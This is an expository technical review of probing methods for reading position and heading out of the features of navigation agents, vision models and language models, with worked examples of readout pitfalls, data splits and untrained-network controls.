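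Such a plot also has points in two corners where small errors look large, because 0 and 360 degrees are the same heading. If the true heading is on the horizontal axis, a heading of 2 degrees reconstructed as 358 appears at the top left, and a heading of 358 reconstructed as 2 appears at the bottom right. Both errors are only 4 degrees. The plots by Lange and colleagues have points in these corners, and their captions give the same explanation.

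### Classifying four headings

An agent in MiniGrid has only four headings, so a researcher can train a linear classifier that computes one weighted sum per heading and picks the heading with the highest sum. If the headings are equally common, chance accuracy is 25%.

The choice of readout can change the result. Suppose an extractor outputs MiniGrid's direction number *d*, which is 0, 1, 2 or 3. A linear classifier can tell all four headings apart by dividing the number line into four intervals. But linear regressions for sine and cosine fail on this feature. The best fit for both is 0.6 − 0.4*d*, so the reconstructed heading is 45 degrees for directions 0 and 1 and 225 degrees for directions 2 and 3, an error of 45 degrees in every case.

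A classifier's accuracy doesn't show whether it confuses neighbouring or opposite headings, so a table of true against predicted headings is a useful addition.

In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) applied linear classifiers to language models that read descriptions of successive turns and of what was visible after each. The classifiers recovered the direction and size of the latest turn with over 99% accuracy in most layers, but were considerably less accurate on the resulting heading. The models can read each turn directly from the text, but the heading requires adding up all the turns so far.

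Heading can also be classified into many narrow bins, but a standard classifier treats a bin one degree away as no better than one on the opposite side. In Woehrer's comparison, five of the 16 architectures sometimes failed to learn with 360 one-degree bins. When the training labels gave partial credit to nearby bins, the failures disappeared and the median architecture's error was 1.9 degrees, lower than with sine and cosine. These networks were trained for the task, though, and a readout fitted to frozen features may have less trouble.

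### What Lange and colleagues reconstructed

Lange and colleagues fitted their two regressions to the first 40,000 steps of a random walk and tested them on the next 40,000.

| Features given to the readout | Reconstructed heading |
|---|---|
| 32 slow features (hSFA) | Accurate to within a few degrees |
| 32 principal components of the images | Similar to hSFA |
| First 32 principal components of NatureCNN's 512 outputs | Effectively noise |

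Overfitting can't explain the good results, because the two regressions had only 66 parameters in total. The readout also revealed more about heading than most of the maps did, because heading tends to appear in later slow features than the six that Lange and colleagues mapped.

The PCA result conflicts with the discussion in the same paper, where Lange and colleagues write that PCA and CNN features barely encode location and heading, if at all. They infer this from the agents' poor performance in StarMazeArm. But an agent could perform poorly because it lacks position information or hasn't learned to use the heading information it has, so the regression is much better evidence of whether the features encode heading.

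Lange and colleagues are also rather vague about accuracy. They describe the reconstructions in words and show them in scatter plots with highly transparent points, which make a small share of reversed headings easy to miss. These plots can also hide a weak signal. If a readout explained just 1% of the variance in sine and cosine, its average error would be about 84 degrees, assuming normally distributed noise. That is better than chance, but the plot would look almost uniform. An average angular error for each extractor would have settled both issues.

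### Why the NatureCNN result is inconclusive

The NatureCNN readout had a harder test than the other two. It received only 32 of the 512 principal components of the network's outputs, taken from the best-performing agent. The samples also came from rooms without the red cube. The training images for hSFA and PCA came from such rooms too, but NatureCNN had trained only in rooms with a cube, and its features may behave differently without one.

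Reducing the outputs to 32 components is partly justified because it gives every readout the same number of features. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which studies how a language model handles hours and months, describes a method by Engels and colleagues that keeps only five components before fitting sine and cosine. But that method is mainly useful for small datasets, where a regression on all the features would overfit. Lange and colleagues had 40,000 samples, or 78 for each of the 512 outputs. Successive samples are similar, so they provide less information than independent ones, but a regression on all the outputs with a penalty on large weights should still have worked.

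There are three plausible reasons for the noise. Heading may be absent from the outputs, it may lie in the discarded components, since low-variance components can still carry information, or the outputs may encode it in a way that no weighted sum can extract. To help separate these explanations, a linear regression and a small neural network could each be trained to predict sine and cosine from all 512 outputs, then tested on the same held-out samples.

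| Linear readout of 512 outputs | Neural-network readout of 512 outputs | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | The discarded components contained heading |
| Fails | Accurate | The encoding is non-linear |
| Fails | Fails | Heading is absent, or too faint for either readout |

If both readouts failed, the network would have lost the heading information, because 32 weighted sums of the image pixels are enough to recover heading. The network's final layer receives 1,536 numbers from the convolutional layers, and a readout of those numbers would show whether the loss happened before or after that point. The researchers should also repeat the test on all five agents, with and without the cube.

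The linear readout of all 512 outputs matters most for navigation because NatureCNN's action scores are weighted sums of the same outputs. If heading is only encoded non-linearly, no action score can directly track the sine or cosine of the heading.

Results from other networks suggest that the discarded components may carry heading information. Mohan and colleagues found that in the deeper layers of several vision networks, similar orientations no longer produced similar activity overall, but a linear readout could still recover the orientation. Ding (2026), in *Beyond the Training Cameras*, measured how much of the variance in the features of eight vision models followed the cosine and sine of the viewing direction. This share was highest in Stable Diffusion 3, at 87%, but that model had the least accurate readout, with an error of 6.9 degrees. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the share was 52%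 and the error only 2.1 degrees. The two measurements used different layers and slightly different features, but they suggest that direction doesn't need to account for a large share of the variance to be read out accurately.

NatureCNN may really have lost heading, since it learned from reward alone and its agents could get by without knowing which way they faced. In StarMazeRandom, the best one turned on the spot until it saw the cube and then walked straight to it. We can't tell from the published experiment which of these possibilities is right. It shows only that heading was not linearly readable from 32 components of one agent's outputs, a much weaker claim than that CNN features don't encode heading.

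### What an accurate readout may depend on

Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026), in *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, studied AI models that answer questions about pictures but do badly when asked how far an object has been rotated. They fitted separate regressions for sine and cosine to the output of each model's image encoder, the part that turns the picture into numbers. The average error was below 3 degrees, so the encoders had kept the orientation. This is another case in which information is linearly readable but the rest of the system uses it poorly. However, a readout this accurate may still work only for the images it was fitted to.

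Each regression, however, covered a single scene, with the picture or an object in it rotated in one-degree steps. A random fifth of the images were used for testing, so nearly every test image closely resembled a training image. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the method works on unfamiliar pictures, and a heading readout for one room is similarly limited as evidence about other rooms.

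Gopinath and colleagues also found that the orientation signal was spread over tens of thousands of features, so maps of single features could easily miss such a signal.

Ding examined which cues a readout relies on. The images showed a red and a blue sphere from different directions, with the camera adjusted to keep the spheres' centres at the same pixels. Linear readouts of all eight models recovered the viewing direction in new scenes to within 2 to 7 degrees. But a small neural network given only measurements of the spheres and their shadows did just as well, with an error of 3.6 degrees. Accuracy alone therefore could not show that the models encoded anything about these images beyond a few visible measurements.

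The difference appeared when the camera moved to places far from any used in fitting.

| Readout | Error at familiar camera positions | Error far from them |
|---|---|---|
| Seven of the eight vision models | 2–5° | 6–8° |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 7° | 22° |
| Neural network on sphere and shadow measurements | 4° | 63° |

The readouts worked in new positions for only some kinds of object. With cylinders, for example, readouts of the two models that Ding tested in detail failed far from the training cameras. The equivalent test for a navigation agent would be to fit the heading readout in one part of a room and apply it in another. Lange and colleagues' test doesn't cover this, because the random walk could visit the same places in both halves of the data.

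A readout sometimes relies on a cue unrelated to the scene. JPEG compression leaves a faint grid in a photograph, and when software rotates the photograph, the grid rotates with it. Woehrer found that some networks read the angle from this grid. One such network's error rose from 2.8 to 24.5 degrees when Woehrer saved the rotated test images as JPEGs again, which largely covered the old grid. The networks that output a cosine and a sine mostly did not use the cue. Miniworld renders each view directly, so this problem shouldn't arise there, but it could in experiments that create new headings by digitally rotating a recorded image.

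A readout is more convincing if it transfers to new environments. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a transformer to find a hidden reward on a 5 by 5 grid after seeing a record of another agent's exploration. Each environment gave the grid squares new random codes, so the transformer could not rely on familiar ones. The researchers fitted sine and cosine regressions to the network's activity in 540 environments and tested the same weights in 60 others. Using activity from the second of the three layers, they recovered the angle from the agent to the goal with high accuracy. This angle is a direction in the grid's fixed frame, not the agent's heading.

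## Reading position out of features by regression

Position is simpler to read out than heading because the coordinates x and y do not wrap around. A researcher records the agent's features and position at many steps, fits a regression from the features to each coordinate, and measures the error on held-out samples. Recent studies have read position from several kinds of agent this way, in some cases very accurately. The significance of such a result depends largely on which samples the researcher held out, and even a nearly perfect readout doesn't guarantee that the agent can find its way.

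### Fitting and scoring a readout

Let f be the feature vector. The linear readout for x is

x̂ = w · f + w₀

and the readout for y has the same form with its own weights. Ridge regression, the usual method, chooses the weights that minimise

Σ (x − x̂)² + α‖w‖²

where the sum runs over the fitting samples and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The penalty α discourages large weights, which helps when many features are similar or samples are few. Researchers usually standardise the features first, because a feature with small values needs a large weight and would otherwise suffer most from the penalty. They choose α by trying several values on the fitting data. Fang and Rajan, for example, tried ten values between 1 and 10,000.

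With too few samples, the ridge penalty can lower the score of even a perfect feature. Suppose a single standardised feature is an exact, rescaled copy of x. With n samples, ridge regression shrinks its weight to n/(n + α) of the correct value. If α is 100, the weight is half the correct value with 100 samples and 97% of it with 3,200.

The standard score is R² on held-out data:

R² = 1 − Σ (x − x̂)² / Σ (x − x̄)²

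where x̄ is the mean of x in the test samples. A perfect readout scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. A readout that does worse than this guess gets a negative score.

The typical error in room units is the standard deviation of x multiplied by √(1 − R²). If an agent visits all parts of a 10-metre-wide room equally, the standard deviation is about 2.9 metres. An R² of 0.90 then means a typical error of 91 cm, 0.99 means 29 cm, and 0.999 means 9 cm, so two scores less than 0.01 apart can differ about threefold in error.

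R² also depends on how widely the agent moved. A typical error of 50 cm gives an R² of 0.97 if the agent covers the full 10 metres, but only 0.25 if it stays within a strip 2 metres wide. Pooling the two coordinates can also hide a failure in one of them. In a corridor 20 metres long and 2 metres wide, a readout that is perfect along the corridor and useless across it has a pooled R² of 0.99. Reporting the error for each coordinate in metres alongside R² is safer.

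### Linear and non-linear readouts

A linear readout can miss position even when the features determine it exactly. Suppose two lamps stand on the x axis, one at 0 and one at a, and the features are the agent's distances d₁ and d₂ from them. Then

x = (d₁² − d₂² + a²) / 2a

No weighted sum of the two distances gives x everywhere on the floor, but a weighted sum of their squares does.

Researchers often fit a small neural network to the same features as the linear readout and compare their scores on held-out data. If the network does much better, some of the position information is probably encoded non-linearly. If the scores are similar, the linear readout has recovered nearly all the position information that the network could.

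Given enough samples, a flexible readout such as a neural network can also learn to compute the camera's position from raw pixels, without the agent's features. Accurate predictions from the agent's features therefore show that position information is present, but only a comparison with raw images and untrained networks can show what the agent's training contributed.

### Which samples to hold out

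Holding out a random fifth of a walking agent's recorded steps makes the test far too easy, because about 96% of the test frames will have the frame just before or just after them in the fitting data. The agent moves at most one step between these frames, so the two images are usually very similar. A readout that copied the position of the most similar fitting frame would often be only a step off, even if it had learned nothing about the layout of the room.

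Drift, described in the section on principal components, is another problem in agents with memory. A regression on hundreds of drifting features can reproduce almost any slowly changing signal within one recording, including x and y, so a random split tests only whether the regression can fill gaps of a few steps.

Stricter splits remove these shortcuts one by one:

| Held-out data | Shortcut it removes | What can still flatter the result |
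|---|---|---|
| Random steps | Fitting noise in individual frames | Near-duplicate frames and slow drift |
| The last part of each recording | Copying from neighbouring frames | Return visits to the same places |
| Whole episodes | Drift specific to one episode | The same room and habitual routes |
| Whole environments | Memorised views of one room | A size and orientation common to all environments |
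| Part of the floor | Memorised views of individual places | Similar views just outside the held-out area |

A split by time should leave a gap between the two parts, so that the first test frames don't closely resemble the last fitting frames. A split by location needs a held-out area several steps wide for the same reason. Holding out the middle of the room tests whether the readout can interpolate between places used for fitting, while holding out one end tests whether it can extrapolate beyond them, which is harder.

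A lower score on a stricter split doesn't always indicate memorisation. If the agent spends the last quarter of an episode in one corner, its position varies less and R² falls even if the error in metres stays the same.

### Foraging agents and a drone with memory

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* split its data by time to avoid near-duplicates. Its agents look for food and water, avoid predators, and see only a 9-by-11-cell window of their arena. A recurrent layer of 512 units carries information from one step to the next. The researchers fitted ridge readouts to this layer on the first 75% of each episode and tested them on the last 25%, with a separate readout for each time offset.

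The readouts recovered room-fixed position better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps before or after the current step. A single readout worked across many arenas with different layouts, and accuracy improved as the agents trained. Accuracy was somewhat higher in networks with about 90% of their connections pruned.

Predicting an agent's future position from its features is less remarkable than it sounds, because these agents slept for about a quarter of their steps and so were often still close to their current position 50 steps later. The paper describes the target both as displacement from the current position and as position relative to the starting point. Predicting displacement is the stronger test, because the current position alone doesn't show which way the agent will go.

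Readouts of agent-centred coordinates did no better than chance, but the agents may still have the information needed to compute them. The conversion formulas given earlier multiply position by the sine and cosine of heading, which a weighted sum can't do, so the readout could fail even if position and heading were both linearly readable.

The comparison was also uneven, because the extra training objective, predicting the agent's own position, used the same 512 units and so favored making room-fixed coordinates easy to extract from them. Without this objective, the readouts fell to chance. The agents then earned less reward in large arenas but not in small ones, and their movement patterns changed little. Reward alone evidently didn't make position linearly readable here, and the agents could still forage when it wasn't.

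In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated drone to reach a destination in a region 20 metres square while avoiding ten other aircraft. Its policy had a recurrent memory of 64 units. They fitted ridge readouts to this memory on 250 episodes and tested them on 250 others. They scored the readouts by one minus the squared error on standardised targets, which is essentially R².

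| Quantity read from the drone's memory | Score |
|---|---|
| Its next action | 0.91 |
| Its current position | 0.80–0.86 |
| Its position and the nearest aircraft's distance, 10 steps earlier | 0.72–0.84 |
| The same two quantities, 30 steps earlier | 0.55–0.64 |

It is unsurprising that the drone's current position can be read out, since its observations include its distances to the edges of the region. Position can be read less precisely from the memory layer than from the observations. If the drone's positions were spread evenly over the region, the scores correspond to an error of about 2.2 to 2.6 metres in each coordinate.

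Conrad and colleagues interpret the decline with time lag as a gradually fading memory, which is plausible, but the drone's limited speed could explain much of the decline. The drone flies 15 cm per step, so it can move at most 1.5 metres in 10 steps and 4.5 metres in 30. If positions are evenly spread, guessing that the drone has not moved would score about 0.97 at 10 steps and at least 0.70 at 30, both higher than the reported scores. To show that the memory stores past positions, a readout would have to outperform one that receives only the current position.

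Conrad and colleagues mainly studied what happens when a supervisor briefly takes over the controls. If a readout fitted to normal flights does badly after an interruption, the memory may have lost the information or may only have encoded it differently. To distinguish these cases, they also fitted separate readouts to the interrupted flights. If a refitted readout works, the information is still there, but the policy may no longer be able to use it because its weights have not changed.

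### Transformers that learn a new grid from examples

Fang and Rajan's transformer, trained on 5 by 5 grids, provides a test across environments. Each environment had new random codes for its squares, so the network had to work out its current position from the record of another agent's moves.

A ridge readout from the second of the network's three layers recovered the square's coordinates in environments not used for fitting. The errors in x and y added up to less than one square, compared with an average of 2.4 for always guessing the centre of the grid. The readout was more accurate at the corners than in the interior, and more accurate from the second layer than from the first. The network's features for different squares had little spatial structure when the record contained only one move, but resembled the layout of the grid after 250 moves.

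The researchers drew these test environments from the transformer's training set to get a wider range of goal locations, so the environments were new only to the readout. The same 25 positions occurred in every environment. The result is therefore good evidence that the network assigns new codes to a shared set of coordinates, but it doesn't test positions that the readout wasn't trained on.

Researchers trained this transformer to imitate optimal actions, without using reward, so it is only indirect evidence about what reinforcement learning produces, even though it solves new navigation tasks.

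Fang and Rajan also found that a quantity can be readable because the features encode position. The value of a square, which falls as the number of moves to the goal increases, was easy to read out. The readout was even more accurate for a version based on straight-line distance, though that version is less useful to an agent that can't move diagonally. The network probably encoded the geometry of the grid, which let the readout approximate both values.

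### Near-perfect readouts and failed plans in LeWorldModel

LeWorldModel is a learned world model that predicts how an image's features will change after an action. It has no policy trained by reward. Instead, a planner tries many action sequences, uses the model to predict the features each would lead to, and repeatedly refines the sequences whose predicted features are closest to those of a goal image. A position readout therefore tests the features that the planner uses, not those of a reinforcement learning agent.

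In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) independently rebuilt the model for TwoRoom, a simple environment in which a red agent moves between two rooms through a door. The images show both rooms, so the agent's position is directly visible, and a successful readout is much less surprising than one from first-person images.

LeWorldModel reported a correlation of about 0.996 between the readout and true position. Singh fitted a ridge readout to 80% of 4,000 held-out frames and tested it on the rest.

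| Readout of 192 features | Held-out R² | Approximate error in each coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (ridge) | 0.9977 | 2.7 units |
| Neural network with two layers | 0.9994 | 1.4 units |

The last column assumes that positions are spread evenly over the arena, which is about 192 units wide. The neural network roughly halves the error, but the linear readout is accurate to within 1.5% of the arena's width. Near-duplicate frames probably didn't inflate these scores much, because the 4,000 frames were chosen at random from 10,000 episodes averaging 92 frames each, so few are close neighbours.

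Two versions of Singh's model had nearly equal readout scores when tested on the same frames with the same procedure. The linear scores were 0.9977 and 0.9971, and the neural network scored 0.9994 on both. The training logs had shown a larger difference, with R² ranging from 0.9922 to 0.9974 in one version and from 0.9305 to 0.9525 in the other. This was because the readouts in the logs used far fewer samples, so the ridge penalty had a much stronger effect. Even within one project, readout scores are comparable only if the number of samples, the penalty and the split are the same.

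The two versions differed in ways the position readout couldn't detect. In the first, an error in the data pipeline gave the model only one of every five actions, so it could not predict the results of a move well. The corrected version's prediction error was 36 times lower. Its features also varied in many more directions, effectively 68 out of 192, compared with 19 in the first version. Position was equally readable in both because the readout tests only the features of the current image, whereas planning also depends on predicting the features of future images.

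Singh had first tested planning in a simplified copy of TwoRoom, with images of 32 by 32 pixels, to save computing time. The copy looked almost the same as the original to a person, apart from a different border and a narrower, higher door. The mismatch was even greater there, with planning doing worse than choosing actions at random for three successive training runs while the linear readout of position scored 0.9916.

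The readout worked well on images from the original environment, but the planner produced its bad plans from images from the copy. In feature space, a typical image from the copy was 61 units from the nearest original image, while original images were typically 2.4 units from one another. Testing the readout on the copy's images would have been a natural check. Before every planning test, Singh now measures how far the environment's images are from the nearest original images, and rejects the environment if the distance is too large.

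Planning could still fail in the correct environment. Singh compared three models on the same 50 episodes for each goal distance, with a limit of 50 steps. Prediction error is relative to the error from assuming that nothing moves, and lower is better.

| Model | Prediction error | Success, goal 25 frames ahead | Success, goal 100 frames ahead | Mean final distance from the farther goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
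| Singh's earlier model | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 40.5 units |
| Developers' released model | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 122.5 units |
| Singh's corrected model | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 116.6 units |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 111.1 units |

For near goals, models that predicted better also planned better, although with 50 episodes the difference between the two best models could be chance. For far goals, the least accurate model did best by a wide margin. The other two reached the goal more often than random actions did, but on average they ended up farther from it. With 150 steps, the earlier model's success rate rose to 80%, while the released model reached 14% and the corrected one 26%.

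Singh suggests that the more accurate models led the planner to choose extreme actions and overshoot, but did not test this. The difference could instead be explained by the earlier model using one past frame where the others used three. The far goals were also unusual, since nearly all came from episodes in which the agent that collected the data had run out of time. Each model came from a single training run. The corrected model, with a position readout of 0.9971, still succeeded 94% of the time on one task and 20% on another. Position was equally readable in both cases, so something else limited its success.

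### Language models on text grids

Language models can also navigate grids written as text, but the text usually gives the agent's position outright. The question is then how the model stores the position, not whether it can infer it.

The map readouts by Arghal and colleagues reached 39.1% accuracy with a linear readout and 75.7% with a non-linear one on 11 by 11 grids. These figures cover every cell, including walls and empty space, so they are a poor measure of how well the readouts locate the agent. The non-linear readout located the agent to within two cells on average, even on 15 by 15 grids, where always guessing the centre would be off by more than six. It tended to mark several cells around the true position as the agent. Overall map accuracy also depends on when researchers record the activity, falling from about 75% to 60% after the model had reasoned about its next move.

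*From Text to Space* (Martorell, 2025) gave LLaMA-3.1-8B a 5 by 5 grid in six text formats, including coordinates, a drawn grid and prose. Linear readouts predicted the positions of the agent and goal better than chance in every layer. But a readout fitted to one format usually failed on the others, with strongly negative R² scores, which suggests that the formats mostly did not share a linear encoding of position.

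These readouts predicted a separate yes-or-no value for each cell instead of predicting x and y, which can change the result considerably. Suppose a model's only features are the agent's exact coordinates. A linear readout of x and y would be perfect, but a readout of whether the agent is in the centre cell would score zero, because the answer doesn't rise or fall steadily with either coordinate. The average score over all 25 cells would be 0.08.

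Inspired by place cells in the brain, Martorell also looked for single units tied to one cell of the grid. For every unit and every cell, a regression tested whether the unit's activation was related to the agent being in that cell. Some units showed such a relation in all six formats, mainly in the middle layers. However, a statistically significant relation can be weak, and a unit whose activation increases with x will also correlate with cells at the edge of the grid. Calling a unit a place unit would require showing that it responds at one cell and not at nearby ones.

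### A readable position without a consistent map

Accurate readouts alone do not show that an agent has an internal map, because a map also has consistent geometry. Nearby places are close together in it, and the point halfway between two places corresponds to the real midpoint.

Suppose a room has nine spots in a row, and the agent has one feature for each spot, equal to 1 there and 0 elsewhere. A linear readout recovers position perfectly by using each spot's coordinate as the weight on its feature. But every pair of spots is equally far apart in feature space. A readout fitted to shuffled coordinates would work just as well, so all the geometry comes from the fitted weights.

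Holding out part of the floor reveals this problem. If the fitting data contain no samples from the fifth spot, ridge regression gives that spot's feature a weight of zero. The prediction there is then the constant w₀, as it would be for any other missing spot, wherever it lies in the row. Random, time and episode splits would not reveal the problem if the fitting data included every spot.

In *Lessons from Reinforcement Learning for Biological Representations of Space*, Muryy, Siddharth and colleagues (2019) tested whether the features of a network that had learned to navigate to a target image supported geometric tasks, such as finding a place between two known locations. The features contained information about location, but were less suited to these tasks than a representation the researchers had designed to be geometrically consistent.

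With a linear readout, averaging the feature vectors from two places always gives a prediction halfway between the two original predictions, because the readout is a weighted sum. A midpoint test is more informative if it checks whether the averaged vector resembles the agent's actual features at the midpoint. In the example with nine spots it does not, because the average for the first and last spots has two features at one half, while the features at the fifth spot have a single 1 in a different place.

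Distances between features can be inconsistent with physical distances even when a linear readout is excellent. In one of Singh's early models, the features of two places in different rooms were 1.79 times as far apart as those of two places in the same room at the same physical distance. This isn't necessarily a flaw, since the agent has to go around the wall through the door, and a representation of travel distance may be more useful for planning than an accurate floor plan. A linear readout can recover x and y in either case, so it can't show which kind of distance the features reflect.

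## Comparing with untrained networks and raw images

In most rooms, the camera image changes with position and heading, so it contains information about both before any network processes it. An accurate readout from a trained network may therefore mean that training made this information easier to extract, or only that the network passed it on. To tell which, researchers repeat the analysis on the same network with random weights and on the image itself, and readouts from both can be surprisingly accurate.

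### Object-recognition networks in a virtual laboratory

Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, tested networks that had never learned to navigate. They built a virtual animal laboratory of about 6 by 11 units. A camera took 24 pictures, 15 degrees apart, at each point of a 17 by 17 lattice within a 2 by 2 square of the laboratory. The researchers passed the images through two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and mixes information between them. They used two versions of each network, one trained to recognise objects in photographs and one with random weights.

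They then fitted ridge readouts to predict the camera's coordinates, its heading and its distance to the nearest wall. They fitted the readouts on every view from a random selection of points and tested them on views from the remaining points. In the main comparison, the selection covered 30% of the lattice, or about 87 of the 289 points.

All six versions did much better than guesses that ignored the image. Luo and colleagues express the location error as a fraction of the square's width, and always guessing the centre gives an average error of about 0.26 in each coordinate. The untrained VGG-16 did worse than the trained one but still had low errors, and the untrained vision transformer gave accurate readouts at every layer tested.

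The test was fairly lenient. Neighbouring points lie only 0.06 of the width apart, and a test point away from the edge has a 94% chance of having at least one of its eight neighbours in the fitting data. A method that looked up the most similar picture might therefore do well too. The heading baseline was also weak because it always guessed 90 degrees. If errors are measured without wrapping around the circle, that guess is off by 109 degrees on average, while a guess of 180 would be off by 90.

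Luo and colleagues also labelled every unit using criteria from neuroscience. A place-like unit needed a patch of activity no larger than half the square, a direction-like unit needed a long mean resultant vector, and a border-like unit had to respond more strongly near one wall than in the centre. Many units in VGG-16 fit at least one label, and most of those fit more than one. The untrained networks also contained such units.

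The researchers then removed the most strongly tuned units and refitted the readouts to the rest. Removing even a large share of these units raised the error very little, about as much as removing the same number at random. Removing the units with the largest readout weights raised the error more, but a readout from the remaining units still worked.

Redundancy can explain this. Suppose each of 100 units equals the agent's x coordinate plus independent noise as large as the spread of x. Averaging all 100 reduces the noise to 10% of that spread, and averaging any 50 reduces it to 14%. No single unit matters much, although each carries information about position. The removal experiment therefore shows that the tuned units aren't necessary for the readout, but they may still carry information about position.

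### The reviewers' objections

The journal eLife published *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* in August 2024 with three anonymous reviews. The editors called the findings important but the evidence for the conclusion incomplete.

One reviewer suspected that the result depended on this particular room. The walls around the square have strong line patterns that differ from view to view, and simple filters could use them to tell places apart. The reviewer also pointed out that place and heading cells in rodents keep working in the dark, which a network that only processes images can't explain.

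Another asked why the study had left out grid cells, and argued that fitting the networks to spatial errors had turned them into navigation networks. That argument is mistaken, because the researchers fitted only the readouts and did not change the networks' weights. Luo and colleagues responded that linear readouts are standard practice in neuroscience.

The third reviewer gave the most detailed criticism, noting that the direction-like units also varied with location, some border-like units seemed to respond to a wall seen from one angle, and few place-like units were independent of heading. The reviewer found it unsurprising that a readout could recover position from many weakly tuned units. To show that tuned units don't matter for navigation, the reviewer argued, the researchers would have to make a network navigate and then disable those units. They would also have to show that brain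 recordings look no better than the control, not merely that a control exists.

Luo and colleagues replied that they had meant the networks as a null hypothesis and a cautionary comparison, not as a model of the brain. They planned to blur the images to match rodent eyesight and to vary the room, but the August 2024 version does not include these experiments.

The reviewers are right that the study provides little evidence about brains. Its warning is easier to act on for artificial agents, because a researcher can make an untrained copy of an agent with almost no effort, run the same images through it, and measure whether the trained agent does better.

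### Why random weights can make position readable

An untrained layer computes many random weighted sums of its input. With enough of them, the features reflect how similar or different the images are, so most of the information survives. A vision transformer also adds each layer's input to its output, so part of the original signal reaches the last layer whatever the weights are.

Random layers can even make information linearly readable that wasn't before. In the corridor example from the first section, the agent's two features are each +1 or −1, and it faces east when their product is +1. No weighted sum of the two recovers the heading. Now add a layer whose units compute a weighted sum and replace negative results with zero:

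| Features | Heading | Unit with weights (1, 1) | Unit with weights (−1, −1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | East | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (−1, −1) | East | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (+1, −1) | West | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, +1) | West | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum of the two units' outputs gives the heading exactly. Even if the layer instead has ten units with random weights, some weighted sum of their outputs will almost certainly recover the heading.

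A linear readout can therefore fail on the raw image and succeed on an untrained network. Luo and colleagues attribute their good readouts to the networks' computational complexity, but they compared the networks only with guesses that ignored the image. Without a readout of the image's pixels as a baseline, we can't tell whether the networks were needed.

### Reading heading straight from the pixels

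The PCA agent in Lange and colleagues' study provides the missing baseline for heading, at least in their rooms. Let x be the list of 14,400 pixel values, x̄ the average image, and vₖ the direction of component k. The score on that component is zₖ = vₖ · (x − x̄). A linear readout of the sine of the heading from 32 scores is then

ŝ = Σ pₖ zₖ + p₀ = (Σ pₖ vₖ) · (x − x̄) + p₀

The bracket on the right is a single list of 14,400 pixel weights, so the readout from the PCA features is also a linear readout of the image. It recovered heading about as well as the readout from the slow features, which means heading was linearly readable from the raw image before any feature extraction.

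A raw image can contain information about heading. In a room with a bright north wall and a dark south wall, for example, the image's average brightness roughly follows the north-south component of the heading.

An accurate heading readout from another extractor in these rooms therefore doesn't show that the extractor computed heading. Slow feature analysis kept the heading information while reducing the image to 32 numbers, but so did PCA. The study has no equivalent baseline for location because Lange and colleagues did not fit a regression to the coordinates.

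Together, the raw image and the untrained network help to locate the source of the information:

| Raw image | Untrained network | Trained network | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Readable | Readable | The image already had it in readable form |
| Not readable | Readable | Readable | The architecture made it readable |
| Not readable | Not readable | Readable | Training made it readable |
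| Readable | Readable | Not readable | Training removed or hid it |
| Readable | Not readable | Not readable | The architecture lost it, and training didn't restore it |

If NatureCNN's heading readout still fails when given all 512 outputs, the result belongs in one of the last two rows. Running the same images through an untrained NatureCNN would show which one. Readouts rarely succeed or fail completely, so researchers compare their errors in metres or degrees.

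### Grid-like units and the claim that they are everywhere

If random weights can produce place-like units, they might also produce grid-like ones. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* argues that grid-like units appear in many kinds of networks, including some for non-spatial tasks. Its evidence is much stronger for navigation than for the other tasks.

The vision-only network mentioned earlier received 64 by 64 pixel images of an empty square room. It learned to output the activity of 256 simulated place cells, each with a bell-shaped field around a random point, so its training explicitly rewarded encoding position. A second network, with an added memory, developed square grids. In a network that tracked its own movements, the grids disappeared when the place cells covered only part of the room, though the training error still became very low. The grid pattern depended on the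 training target, as in the dispute over Banino and colleagues' network.

For the non-spatial test, the researchers used pictures of handwritten digits and everyday objects. They arranged the pictures on a plane with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together, and trained a network to predict each picture's place on the plane. This turned image classification into a location task. When they mapped the units' activity on the plane, they found scattered spots, which they describe as "non-grid".

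Even the spots may not be due to training. The network's input was the same data that t-SNE had used to draw the map, so neighbours on the map were similar inputs. An untrained network also tends to give similar inputs similar activations. None of the study's four sets of experiments includes an untrained network, so they can't show whether training produced the spots.

Later work suggests that "ubiquitous" describes place-like units better than grid-like ones. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) trained the same network from ten random seeds and found an average of 299 place-like units (standard deviation 5) and 30 grid-like units (standard deviation 19). Place-like units emerged in nearly all settings, but grid-like units did not appear when more of the input was masked.

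### When untrained networks fail

A readout from an untrained network is most likely to fail when the current input doesn't contain position or heading. Banino and colleagues' network, for example, had to estimate its position by adding up its movements, and its error was more than five times as large without training.

*Emergence of functional and structural properties of the head direction system* (2019) found a similar contrast in single units. Its recurrent network of 100 units received a starting heading and then had to track its turns. After training, some units responded to heading, and others responded to a combination of heading and the speed of turning in one direction. Before training, the units showed no pronounced combined tuning, even with each unit's colour scale stretched to make any variation as visible as possible.

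An agent with a camera and a memory lies between these cases. Its current image may be enough to locate it in most places, but not where two places look alike. The comparison with an untrained network is more informative if the researcher reports results for the look-alike places separately, because those are the only places where the agent needs its memory to locate itself.

### Controls that change the labels

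Other controls keep the network but change the positions or headings that the readout must predict, to test whether the fitting procedure alone could produce a good score.

| Control | What the researcher does | What a high score on it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Pairs each feature vector with the position from a random other sample | The readout overfits, or test data have leaked into the fitting data |
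| Labels shifted in time | Moves the whole sequence of positions by a large random number of steps | Two slowly changing signals can match by chance |
| Labels shuffled within each place | Swaps headings only among samples from the same spot | The agent's habits make heading predictable from place |
| Random label for each place | Gives every spot an arbitrary label that stays the same on each visit | The readout can recognise and memorise individual spots |

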